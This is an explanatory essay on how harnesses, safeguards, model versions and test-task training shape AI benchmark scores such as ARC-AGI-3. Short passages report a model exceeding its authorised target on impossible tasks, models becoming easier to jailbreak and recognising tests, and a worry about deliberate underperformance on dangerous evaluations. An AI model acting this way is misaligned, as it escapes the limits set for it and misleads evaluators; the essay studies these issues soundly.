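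About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for both features. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

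In one respect, the gap between the harnesses is evidence of in-context learning. Astra's weights were the same in both, so the extra points must have come from what remained in the context, including the model's earlier reasoning about the game. Astra's notes are also relevant to whether models can build new structure from context. In one game it wrote "9−=(39,4)" to link an operation to the position of the control that performs it, and it used similar shorthand to write plans of several moves. The game didn't supply the symbols or the rules they stood for.

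Neither score isolates in-context learning, though. A model can do badly on the Standard harness because it never worked out the rules, or because it worked them out but took poor notes. It can do well on the Provider Adapter harness partly because post-training taught it to explore and plan, perhaps on similar games. A cleaner experiment would keep the model, game and harness fixed and change only the evidence, for example by replacing the record of earlier moves with one from a game with different rules. If the model was learning from the record, it should then play worse.

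Several other systems have since reached similar scores. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't identify the harness used for each score, and it seems to include scores from both. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the official harness of July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that scores can come from either harness. Scores still vary widely among other models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which uses static puzzles, but 3.26% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

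Comparisons that ignore the harness can badly mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra's improvement over Sol was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Comparing Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can also mislead, because Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the withheld ones, where Sol had done worse even with the same harness. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testers also had time to try Opus 5 at only one effort level.

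### Leaving out one part at a time

A base model usually scores lower than its post-trained version when each gets one attempt per problem. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B scored roughly half as high without post-training. With hundreds of attempts, however, some base models score higher than their post-trained versions. Base models also score lower without a helpful prompt, as URIAL's instructions and examples showed for Llama-2-7B.

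There is less evidence about the system prompts of deployed products. ARC Prize gives every model the same system prompt. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show how much the prompt matters. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which builds test environments from ARC-AGI-3 and two other benchmarks, treats any change to a task's description as a change to the environment. On that view, two scores are comparable only if the agents received the same description, observations and available actions.

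The effect of a smaller reasoning budget depends on the harness. Reducing reasoning effort from maximum to none lowered Astra's score by 27.5 points on the Standard harness but only 1.9 on the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra also scored lower with low effort than with none. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in visible notes, which are kept, while a model with a little hidden reasoning loses it.

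Leaving out tools generally lowers scores, but few of the measured comparisons change only the tools. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and plans with it. They report a score of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.33% on the official harness. ARC Prize has not verified the Schema score, and the procedure favours high scores because, when a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

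ARC Prize also ran Astra with a sandbox for running code. In a maze-like game, Astra wrote one program to find paths, then others to handle combat and patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

Designers can also build knowledge into a harness. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and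 costs.

Memory from earlier sessions can help even more. The software vendor Agno reports from its own testing that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 alone and 96.42 after receiving notes on what GPT-5.6 had learned, while using a third of the output tokens. If the notes covered the same games, the smaller model was following a guide instead of discovering the rules, so its score measures something quite different from a first-time player's score.

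Safeguards are the main exception, because leaving them out tends to raise scores. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports on GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra. The filters acted in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra came first when those three fields were excluded. However, Astra might also be weaker in those fields, so excluding them doesn't show how it would rank with the filters off.

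A deployed system may pass a task to a different model. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. Excluding them makes sense for measuring Fable itself, but a measure of what customers would receive should include the fallback's answers.

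### Which version evaluators choose

An evaluator testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack has good reason to remove its safeguards first. An attacker might get round them, so refusals would lower the score more than they lower the danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests of six versions, including an early one with minimal tuning, two "helpful-only" versions and the final release. In its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024), METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to correct for refusals and other failures that further tuning could easily fix.

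A pure base model would be a poor substitute for a helpful-only version. It hasn't learned to refuse, but it also hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools reliably, and an attacker would want both abilities.

It also matters whether two models in a comparison had the same safeguards. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. If Astra had safeguards, they may explain some of the difference.

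Developers also change safeguards in response to test results, so an early test may not describe the version they release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on a later OpenAI system card, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusals after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards). The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Thezvi worries that models may deliberately do badly on some dangerous tasks. If they do, removing the safeguards would not be enough to reveal their abilities.

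A developer may also deploy more than one version of a system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, this model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. The public version is less capable, so a test of either version would misjudge what users of the other can do.

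Outsiders often can't test a deployed model's base version. Developers have published base versions of many open models, such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, but access to those of leading closed models is much rarer. Zhao and colleagues tested the base version of GPT-4, but ARC Prize accesses closed models such as Astra through the developers' commercial interfaces, which serve post-trained models. Most outside research on base models therefore concerns open ones, and applying it to the leading closed systems requires the further assumption that open and closed models behave alike.

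### What base-model tests are good for

A base-model test is the right choice when the question is about pretraining. Researchers can test copies saved during training to find out when an ability appears, as Wen and colleagues did with OLMo3. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) does this for factual knowledge and finds that the timing depends on the form of the question. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It became competent at judging whether a statement was true only in a late stage of pretraining.

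The model couldn't always retrieve a fact in one format just because it could in another. Among facts that it could already retrieve in some other way, only 31.9% became available for sentence completion by the expected step, compared with 72.3% for multiple choice. Anyone who claims that a model learned a fact at a certain point in pretraining therefore has to specify the question used to test it. Post-training could reduce these differences by giving the model practice with every format.

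Base models also allow a fairer comparison of training data. If two models of the same size learn from different texts and then go through different post-training, a difference between the final models could come from either stage. The model trained on text from before 1931 is an extreme case, because its developers chose the data to learn what a model can do without modern material.

The third use is to limit the effects of tuning towards a benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating. A developer who trains on leaked test questions is cheating, but one who adds many multiple-choice questions because the benchmark uses them is only preparing the model for that kind of task. The paper calls this training on the test task, and it can make one model look better than another that had less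 practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjust for differences in test preparation by giving every model the same practice on relevant material before the test. Before the adjustment, newer models seemed to make better use of the same amount of pretraining computation than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After it, old and new models followed the same trend, and scores began to rise at much smaller model sizes. Most cases of apparently emergent abilities also disappeared.

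Testing only base models is a weaker remedy because it avoids post-training tuning but not practice material that developers mix into pretraining, as the OLMo 2 team did with FLAN. Checking for copied questions doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near duplicates and similar meanings. A check this careful can find reused items, but a model can still get a lot of practice on new tasks of the same kind.

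A model can score well on a benchmark after training only on that benchmark's kind of puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a score in the range of much larger reasoning models, and about 17% of those in the second. These results don't imply that it has the general abilities of a large language model with the same score.

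Something similar may have helped on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify the training data. The same doubt applies to every model developed after ARC-AGI-3 launched, including Astra.

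### Matching the version to the question

| Question | Version to test |
|---|---|
| Did the ability come from pretraining? | Base models saved at several points, with more than one question format |
| Which training data teach a task better? | Base models of equal size, after equal practice on the task |
| What did post-training add? | The base and post-trained versions, each with a suitable prompt and one or many attempts |
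| Does the model learn from this context? | One fixed version, with the relevant context intact, removed or altered |
| What could an attacker do? | A post-trained version without safeguards, with tools and a strong harness |
| What will a customer get? | The deployed system with its usual settings, safeguards and fallbacks |
| Which developer's model is better? | Both models on a shared harness, with results from each developer's own settings reported separately |

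A tester who wants to divide a total gain among its causes also needs to test intermediate versions. In an invented example, a bare base model scores 10% on a set of tasks, and the same model with a good prompt, post-training and tools scores 80%.

| Added to the base model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Prompt | 30% |
| Post-training | 45% |
| Tools | 10% |
| Prompt and post-training | 50% |
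| Prompt and tools | 35% |
| Post-training and tools | 75% |
| All three | 80% |

If the tester adds the prompt first, then post-training, then tools, the gains are 20, 20 and 30 points. If the tester adds tools first, they add nothing, because the bare model can't call them. The prompt then adds 25 points and post-training 45. The total is 70 points either way, but tools are the largest contributor only in the first order.

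The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids choosing an order by averaging each part's gain over all six possible orders. Here it assigns about 13 points to the prompt, 41 to post-training and 16 to tools. This is a convention for dividing up a joint effect, and it doesn't predict the effect of removing one part from the finished system. Removing tools would lower the score by 30 points, and removing the prompt would lower it by only 5. Calculating the average also requires all eight scores, and comparing a bare base model with the finished product provides only two.
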